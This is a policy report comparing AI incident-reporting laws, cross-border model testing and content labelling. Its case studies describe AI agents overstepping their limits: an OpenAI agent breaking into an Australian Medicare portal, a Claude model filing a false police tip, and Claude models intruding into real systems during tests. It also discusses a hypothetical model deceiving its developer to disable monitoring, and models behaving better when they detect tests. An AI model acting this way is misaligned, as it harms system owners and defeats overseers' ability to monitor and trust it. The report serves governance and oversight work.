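The main laws count their deadlines from when a company learns of an incident, but they define that moment differently. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovery. Suppose an engineer notices odd traffic on Monday, the team concludes on Thursday that its model probably caused it, and a week later the team finds a log that confirms this. New York's 72 hours start on Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it found the log.

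A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company never looks for incidents. A developer that searches its old logs thoroughly will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, developers should keep monitoring models after release. Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a deadline for finding an incident.

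### What counts as an incident

Suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model recommends a fatal dose of a medicine to a patient in Lyon and another in San Diego, and both die. Under the EU code, the developer has ten days to report the death in Lyon. California does not require a report of the death in San Diego, because one death from bad advice is neither a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it nor a loss of control over the model.

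Suppose a model deceives its developer to switch off the monitoring software, and nobody is hurt. SB 53 requires a report if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's list mostly covers harms that have already happened, so it might not include this event. CSIS found that the EU also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than any American state, since it includes disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to the environment.

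| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems, such as medical or hiring software) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws on fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened | Officials must protect trade secrets | The national authority must tell the European Commission at once |
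| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above | Foreign regulators may be told under a confidentiality agreement |
| California SB 53 | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public safety authority | Exempt from public records requests | The office may tell the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government |
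| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Incidents above a set size, such as a leak of personal data on over a million people | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data | The national regulator, for major incidents |

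China's rules cover AI services along with other services on Chinese networks. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will have little effect until the act's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

The deadlines all apply together, but the definitions of a reportable incident are harder to combine. If a company reported everything to every government, governments would receive many reports that their laws do not require and that they may lack the staff to read. If it reports only what each law requires, each government gets a different list of incidents, and their totals are not comparable.

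The last column matters most for people abroad. Most of these reports go to an authority in the territory that made the law, then to a higher authority there. Only the EU's act expressly allows sharing them with foreign regulators, and it doesn't require it.

### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time.

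OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. They wrote that the model, without an account or password, had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The model had read parts of the program files and written a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

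Services Australia did not open the email until the following afternoon, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. From the breach to that point, the delay was therefore

54 days to notice + 29 days to tell Australia + 9 days to reach the prime minister's office = 92 days.

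A reporting deadline limits only the second of these delays. If OpenAI had told Australia within five days of recording the incident, the total would still have been 68 days. A duty to search the logs sooner could have saved more time than a stricter deadline. The nine days were lost inside the Australian government, where foreign law was not an obstacle.

OpenAI said it took 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The company conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings. The EU's code avoids this choice between speed and completeness by asking for a short first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

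### Why no rule required a warning to Australia

The Medicare breach was probably not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, although the law was in force and covers OpenAI. Nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing published suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The same gap had already appeared in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to that hack. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

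California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 alleged incidents that it had not disclosed, using the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). These old, general laws may penalize a company afterwards, but they do not specify whom it must warn or when.

New York's reporting duty does not begin until January 2027, and its definition of an incident would probably have excluded the Medicare breach too. The EU's code comes closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed it, and a model that runs commands on a government's server without permission could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by about 17 August. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and it is unclear whether they cover an agent that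 OpenAI was using only internally. Even if they did, the AI Office would not have had to share the report.

Australia had no law that required AI developers to report such an incident. Its data breach laws generally put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which works badly when that organisation does not know it has been hacked. Services Australia, for example, learned of the breach from OpenAI.

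So none of these rules would have got the warning to Australia. OpenAI sent it voluntarily and late. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the timeliness and method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no duty and set no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". Legislation is due in 2027.

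If every country required developers to warn the owner of any system their models break into, and the government of the country where that system is located, the warning would go directly to those who need it. The developer knows which server its agent attacked and can usually find out who runs it. These laws would not need to be compatible with each other.

Direct notice has two limits. A small country may struggle to enforce its law against a company with no office there, and the developer cannot tell who else is exposed. If the weakness in the Medicare portal came from software that other governments use, their systems may have it too, and only an authority that receives the report can warn them. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, has since published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, which advises organisations there on protecting themselves.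 For the same advice to help a hospital in Canada, somebody has to send it, and the recipient has to be able to tell which systems it concerns.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller incident in the United States had a similar delay, even though it crossed no national border. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the incident took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

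No frontier law covers this either, because Pennsylvania does not have one and a false tip that injures nobody falls outside California's definition. The Philadelphia police waited about two months for news from a company in their own country, so distance and foreign law don't seem to explain Australia's long wait. In both cases the developer was slow to notice what its model had done, and no AI law then gave it a deadline for telling the organisation affected.

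These incidents did little damage, and a law that required a report of every misdirected web form would make the serious ones harder to notice. But a harmless incident can reveal a dangerous fault. An agent that ignores the limits of its task on a statistics website may ignore them on a hospital's network. This is a reason to require short reports of near misses, even if full reports remain limited to serious harm.

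### The OECD's common form

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It has 29 fields in eight groups, and only seven of the fields are compulsory. The table shows the framework filled in for the Medicare breach, and where similar information appears in the reports that two of the laws require.

| OECD group | What it records | The Medicare breach | Where the laws ask for it |
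|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Description, date, place, and the system and organisations involved | An OpenAI agent ran commands on a Services Australia server on 19 June | SB 53 requires a date and a short description; the EU code also asks which model it was |
| Harm details | Type and severity of harm | Unauthorised access; no evidence that it saw patients' records | The EU code asks for the resulting harm |
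| People and planet | Who was affected, and which rights or principles were at stake | Services Australia | The EU code asks for the victims or affected group |
| Economic context | The industry, and whether the service is critical | Public health insurance | The EU deadline is shorter for critical infrastructure |
| Data and input | The data behind the system's behaviour | A request to research medical spending | Could go in the EU code's account of the chain of events |
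| AI model | What kind of model it is | An internal agent without the usual safeguards | SB 53 asks whether the incident involved internal use |
| Task and output | What the system was doing, and how independently | Research on the web, without a person approving each step | The EU code's chain of events |
| Other information | Anything else that helps explain the incident | An earlier failed attempt on another health agency | The EU code asks for patterns and the root cause |

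Most of the information the laws call for fits in the OECD's form. The rest is mainly legal. SB 53 requires the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Under the EU code, the developer reports what it has done about the event and what it thinks the authorities should do. A developer could fill in the common fields once and attach a page for each law.

The benefit of a common form grows with the number of countries. If n countries each use their own form and want to read each other's reports, they need n(n − 1) translations, one in each direction between each pair. If they translate through a common form instead, each country needs only two, one into it and one out of it, for a total of 2n. Five countries would then need 10 translations instead of 20, and forty would need 80 instead of 1,560.

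A shared form prevents loss of meaning only if its fields have exact definitions. For example, according to Bot Mutiny, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the Medicare breach to 18 June, while the tabled documents dated it to 19 June. Both are probably right, because 4 a.m. in Canberra is still the previous day in California. A database that recorded dates without a time zone might list the breach twice. Severity is harder to define, because there is no standard way to convert one official's "minor" into another's "serious". Albanese considered the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

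The OECD framework also leaves the biggest gap open because it is voluntary and describes what a report should contain, but not who must send one, when, or to whom. If it had been law everywhere in June 2026, the email Australia received would have had better content but arrived on the same day. The European Commission said it aimed for consistency with the framework when it drafted guidance on serious incidents in 2025, so the framework may at least influence the forms that regulators design.

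### Overlapping cyber reports and the FIRE format

Governments have tried to simplify incident reporting before, in cybersecurity and finance. A 2022 US law required the Department of Homeland Security to count the federal rules requiring companies to report cyber incidents. In September 2023 the department counted 45 rules in force, run by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. A bank had 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious incident. A publicly traded bank also had four business days to tell investors once it judged the incident material. A hospital that lost patients' records had up to 60 days to report the loss.

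The department recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, a common timetable and a model form. The 2022 law also lets a company skip the new national report if it has already sent another agency substantially the same information within a similar time, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. This exemption is mutual recognition between regulators of one country. It depends on a rule from the federal cyber security agency, CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize it. No public figures show that the effort has reduced duplicate reports.

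FIRE, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, is the closest existing model for an international AI form. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, published it in April 2025 because an attack on one international bank can require reports to many supervisors. FIRE defines 99 items of information, about half of them optional. They cover who is reporting, what happened, what the effects were and how the incident ended. A bank can use the same items for its first, interim and final reports. The board also published a machine-readable version, so a supervisor's software can import a foreign bank's report without anyone retyping it.

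Each authority still decides whether to use FIRE, which incidents must be reported and how quickly. A bank that must report an incident to ten supervisors will therefore still send ten reports, but it could fill them in from one set of answers. It is too early to say how much time this saves. No one has published a count of duplicate reports before and after adoption, and the board plans to hold a workshop in 2027 on the experience of adopting the format.

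Both efforts began after dozens of rules were in place and every agency had its own form, its own database and reasons for keeping them. AI regulators have far fewer rules to reconcile. California and New York define an incident in almost the same way, and New York's reporting duty has not yet begun, so a common form would be easier to adopt now than after ten more laws pass.

### Comparisons of safety documentation

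Incident reports are easier to understand when the receiving government already has a description of the model, such as what its developer tested and which limits it set. In 2024, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaign groups, compared eight policy frameworks for this documentation from the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and international bodies. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, by Howell and Ifayemi, found no significant incompatibility among them, mainly because the frameworks specified so little about the form and content of the documents. Howell and Ifayemi expected problems once the EU filled in the details. Rules on documentation have since become more detailed.

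The rules have since become more detailed. Under the EU's code, for instance, a developer keeps each version of its model documentation for ten years and responds within 14 days when companies that build on the model request it. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed over 40 regulatory documents in *Global AI Governance Overview*, found many overlapping requirements, and warned that a single decision by an AI system can break several laws and incur a separate penalty under each.

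That is a problem of cost and liability, and the documents remain largely compatible. CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026 and found that all of them call for developers to assess a model's risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. A developer can write one long document and use it everywhere. The frameworks differ on which risks the document should cover, so a version written only for California may omit large-scale manipulation, which the EU includes.

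Howell and Ifayemi recommended that governments agree early about which models their rules cover, and warned that interoperability should not mean settling for the lowest common denominator. The warning applies even more to incident reports. If governments had adopted SB 53's definition as the world standard in 2025, their reports would have been fully comparable, but none would have had to include the Medicare portal.

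### Secrets and candour

Companies have good reasons to be wary of sending reports to many governments. An early report on the Medicare breach would have described a way into a government server that still worked. It might also have revealed how OpenAI tests its agents, which competitors would like to know. Every additional recipient is another place from which the report can leak. If each of n recipients has an independent probability p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

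1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 33 per cent with forty. Real risks are not equal or independent, but the calculation is a fair argument against sending full technical details to every government.

It is a weaker argument against sending a warning. The server's owner needs the details at once to repair it. Other governments need to know which software is affected and what to do about it, but they can often wait for the rest until there is a repair. Public summaries can be anonymised, as California's yearly summaries will be when they begin in 2027.

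People may also stop being frank. An engineer who expects a report to become evidence in court will write as little as possible, and a company may prefer not to investigate closely, since most reporting deadlines start only when it knows something. Aviation has dealt with this by separating reporting from punishment. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The 2022 cyber law similarly limits the use of companies' reports in enforcement and lawsuits.

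A pilot's unreported mistake can usually be discovered through a copilot, a controller or a flight recorder, but an AI company may hold the only record of an incident. Protecting honest reports therefore makes sense only if there is a serious penalty for hiding an incident, and the protection should cover the report without excusing the conduct it describes. The protection also has to apply across borders. If a report is privileged in California but a court in another country can demand a copy from its own regulator and use it against the company, lawyers will advise the company to write every report as if it will be read in the least protective country. Regulators that want candid reports from abroad will need to agree on what recipients may do with them, even if they never agree on a common reporting form.

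## Whether one country's model tests can serve another

Governments test AI models to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Few countries can do this well. A regulator in Chile or Ghana may have no access to unreleased models, no simulated network for a model to attack, and no staff who have run such a test. Relying on British or American results would save it a lot of time and money, but only if the tests covered what it needs to know.

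### What a test consists of

A tester picks a version of the model, gives it tools and instructions, and lets it attempt a task a set number of times. The tester then scores the attempts and compares the score with a pass mark. Suppose institutes in two countries both ask whether the same AI model can break into a hospital's computers:

| Part of the test | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The public release, with its safeguards on | An early version, with its safeguards off |
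| Tools | A web browser | A command line and hacking software |
| Instructions | One sentence stating the goal | Detailed advice on how to plan an attack |
| Attempts | 3 | 10 |
| What counts as success | Control of the whole network | Access to one computer |
| Pass mark | The model fails if most attempts succeed | The model fails if any attempt succeeds |

Two countries can test the same model correctly and reach different results. Country A might pass it because its test measures something close to what an ordinary user could do with the model, while country B fails it because its test measures what a skilled attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. A minister who saw only "pass" and "fail" would wrongly think the two countries' institutes disagreed about the model.

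Real tests vary in the same ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Part of that gap may be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least this much in roughly one comparison in three.

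The number of attempts a model gets can change the result of a test. A model that succeeds at a task 30 per cent of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). One institute could therefore report that the model cannot do the task, and another that it can, if the first allowed one attempt and the second allowed ten.

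The choice of tasks can matter even more. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the OpenAI model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software vulnerabilities, but 39 per cent when the test used vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A regulator who received only the first score would have a poor idea of what the model could do with a new vulnerability.

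### The joint testing exercises

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have been trying to make their tests comparable. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the UK became the network's coordinator. China is not a member, although its companies make many of the leading open models.

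The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether its answers stuck to a text it was given, and on its performance in several languages. Meta publishes that model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so each institute could run the same model on its own computers.

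In February 2025, the network tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The institutes tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

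Both people and AI models graded the answers. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, but so did the AI graders, whose reliability varied when the institutes compared them with human reviewers. This makes differences between languages hard to interpret. If a share h of a model's answers is harmful, and the grader catches a share s of those but wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the measured rate is

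m = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu. An English grader that catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones will report a rate of 2.9 per cent. A Telugu grader that catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 6 per cent will report 7.3 per cent. The model would look two and a half times as harmful in Telugu, although the true rate is the same in both languages. A regulator in Hyderabad needs the grader's error rates in Telugu as well as the model's score.

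The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The institutes used public sets of tasks and a mix of open and closed models. They focused on problems with testing methods, because AISI and its partners wanted common practices for testing agents more than a ranking of models.

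The participant lists for both 2025 exercises include every member except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The exercises did not commit anyone to accept another institute's results, but they were valuable practice, because institutes that cannot get matching results from the same prompts have little reason to rely on each other's verdicts.

In 2026 the network has mainly produced guidance. It met in Seoul in July and completed its first best-practice document, which covers how to choose tasks, record what a model does and make results comparable. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions no fourth exercise, but says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

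### The UK's Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier tests of this kind contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one did not. The models started with a computer connected to the network but no network password, and had to take over the administrator's account in the research department's system.

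Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. Its 12 successes are strong evidence that it can reliably succeed on this network, since a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in twenty.

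However, a mistake in the setup gave the models more access than AISI intended. According to the technical report, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a wrongly configured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test had other limits. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, one Windows security feature was off, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

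A foreign regulator could conclude from this record that an attacker who gets past a company's outer defences, and has a version of these models without safeguards, could take over a carefully protected network for a few hundred dollars. That is alarming enough to justify telling hospitals and power companies to check their own systems. The record does not show that the models would have broken in from outside, or that the public versions would do the same. Because AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the regulator would also need OpenAI to confirm that the released model did not differ in any way that mattered.

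AISI's result is more useful abroad because AISI was open about the router, so other institutes know what to correct if they repeat the test. Once the network exists, twelve runs cost about $2,000 at the median price, but the network took five months to build. AISI could probably help its partners more by lending them a corrected network than by sending them its scores, as long as the details did not leak to developers who might train their models on it.

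The word "hardened" might confuse a regulator who looked for a second opinion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Yet the same model beat AISI's network, which was also hardened. Both findings can be right because the testers used different targets, but without a common definition of "hardened" they seem to contradict each other. Risk levels on the tracing gateway lost meaning in the same way.

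### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed a different kind of evidence, a company's argument about the risks of its own models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR reviewed the internal version, which included material left out of the public one, and published its opinion on 20 October.

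In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than outsiders would suppose.

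A foreign regulator can learn from this that the public report makes the monitoring look better than it is. But because the regulator cannot see the examples, it cannot tell how much better, or whether the weakness would matter for how people use the models in its own country, so it has to trust METR's judgement. If the risk was low because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, that judgement will stop applying when Anthropic builds a more capable one.

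The terms of the review are another reason for a regulator to be careful. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and after its comments Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. The review was also fairly light, since it relied only on the internal report. METR expected different terms for later work.

By November, METR had wider access to Anthropic's data and the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything METR's findings depended on. Anthropic also had the right to make cuts, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so a reader abroad at least knows which topics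 were left out, though not the details.

This kind of review can still change what a regulator believes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI doing research and development was very low. On the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A government that read only the company's reports would have missed both objections.

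### What has to match before a country can reuse a result

The regulator needs to know that the foreign institute tested the same model, with the same safeguards, that people in the regulator's country use. This is easy for an open model, because anyone can compute a hash of the file and check that it matches the hash of the tested file. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the regulator has to trust the developer or repeat a sample of the test. If rerunning 20 of the original 200 tasks gives very different results, something has changed.

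The two countries also need a shared method, or at least a description detailed enough to show where their methods differ. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the network's members agreed that testers should state what they are testing for, describe each test separately, explain how they got the best performance out of the model, and give the uncertainty in their results. The members had not agreed on how flexible a standard report form should be.

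The tester must be competent and free to report bad news. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for testers who have full editorial control, who do not belong to an AI company, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. The October review would not meet the first condition because Anthropic had a veto over it, even though the company did not use the veto. Independence does not guarantee skill, since AISI is independent of OpenAI and still misconfigured a router.

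Access to evidence is the hardest technical condition to meet, because there are good reasons to withhold some of it. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as biological test questions and working jailbreaks. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, since they might end up in the next model's training data. One answer is to publish the method and share the sensitive parts with other governments in confidence, though this carries the same risks of leaks and forced disclosure as sharing incident reports.

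If all these conditions hold, regulators in two countries can agree on what a model does and still disagree about whether to allow it. Suppose both accept that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-defended network for $168. One might restrict the model because its hospitals run old software. The other might want its hospitals to have the model quickly, so they can find their weaknesses before criminals do. Each regulator needs local facts about how badly its hospitals are protected, which no foreign test can provide. Each must also decide how much danger to accept in exchange for the benefits, a political choice that better testing will not settle.

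A country can use another country's test results without accepting its judgment about whether a model is safe. This is much easier if institutes report the score and the pass mark separately. If an institute certifies only that a model is "safe", other countries can't separate the test result from the foreign government's choice of pass mark.

### Standards for AI testing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No European standard sets out those protocols yet, and the code of practice fills the gap for companies that sign it. For high-risk systems, the EU has asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted can presume that it complies with the rules the standard covers. The EU postponed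 its high-risk rules partly because the standards were late.

The act also allows testing bodies outside the EU to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. This provides a legal route to mutual recognition, but countries also need assessments they can recognise. Faveri, Shank and colleagues warned in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (2025) that AI certification schemes were multiplying without mutual recognition agreements between them. Governments already accept each other's evaluations of security software under the Common Criteria, a scheme that relies on a shared method and approved laboratories.

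International standards cover parts of AI assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and a company can be certified under it without anyone testing what its models can do. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the accuracy of systems that sort things into categories, such as healthy and diseased tissue. ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what makes a laboratory competent, whatever it tests. None of the three explains how to test whether an AI agent can break into a network.

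The network's new guidance addresses that problem more directly. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency, and advises testers to pay attention to the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Although participation is voluntary, the tests will need a consistent method if their results are to be useful abroad.

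Chin and colleagues want to go further and launch a global benchmark for AI safety and security. A common benchmark would make scores easy to compare, but developers would have a strong incentive to train for it. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that this is already a problem with tests of whether models behave as intended, because outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the test. She also points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Governments could agree now on how to report tests, but it would be premature to standardize a test for that kind of risk.

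### Why several countries should run their own tests

Every test can miss something. If one test has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, three independent tests have only a 2.7 per cent chance of all missing it (0.3³). If the three institutes share a tool, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a fault in it blinds all of them, the chance that nobody notices the danger rises to about 12 per cent:

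0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 0.124

Adding more institutes that run the same test would barely help, because most of the remaining risk comes from the fault they share. Countries therefore gain more from adding a tester that uses different methods.

Tests built by the same supplier can share a fault, as Anthropic found in 2026. Its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during four cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. The same outside partner had built all four, and a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search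 of about 481 million transcripts that found no other incidents as serious.

Two institutions can also disagree about what the same evidence means. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's tests and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. AISI and Anthropic both investigated, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's report. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but not on why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness of being tested.

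If newer models behave well because they recognise a test, ten institutes could all observe good behaviour and still be wrong about what the models do in ordinary use. Any country relying on their results could then be misled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected test awareness among the limits of its own argument. Repeating tests does not protect against this error unless some of the tests look very different from the others or use records of how people actually use the models.

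Extra tests also have drawbacks. If each of ten institutes has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, and one failure is enough to block it everywhere, the model has a 40 per cent chance of being blocked. When institutes disagree, governments should compare the institutes' methods before acting, unless the danger is immediate. Each additional institute is also another place from which a model without safeguards could leak. A few well-equipped institutes with different methods could do the full tests, and smaller countries could repeat a sample of them in their own languages and on copies of their own systems.

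## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Labels on AI-generated content are for anyone who comes across it, perhaps after it has passed through several countries, whereas model tests are written for regulators and other specialists. The EU, China, California and India now all require some kind of label, and a company can usually comply with all four sets of rules at once. But a label required by one law can disappear or become unreadable before the content reaches people in another jurisdiction.

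### Visible notices, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible notice is text or an icon on a picture, or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. It can come from the AI tool, the person who publishes the content or the platform that shows it. People need no software to read or hear the notice, but anyone can remove it by cropping the picture or cutting the first few seconds of the recording.

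Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date. Ordinary metadata is easy to fake, so the main industry standard adds a digital signature. The standard is named after the group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The AI tool writes a statement, such as "an AI system created this video on 3 December", and computes a hash of the video. It then signs both with a secret key:

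signature = Sign(secret key, statement + hash of the video)

Anyone can check the signature with free software and the company's public certificate. If someone has altered a video frame or a word of the statement, the check fails. Editing software that supports C2PA can add a second signed statement that refers to the first, so the file contains a record of its history.

The signature reveals changes to the statement, but anyone can still delete the whole statement. A screenshot never contains it, and many websites drop metadata when they compress uploads. A company can keep a copy of the statement online and use a watermark or a fingerprint of the content to find it again, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains.

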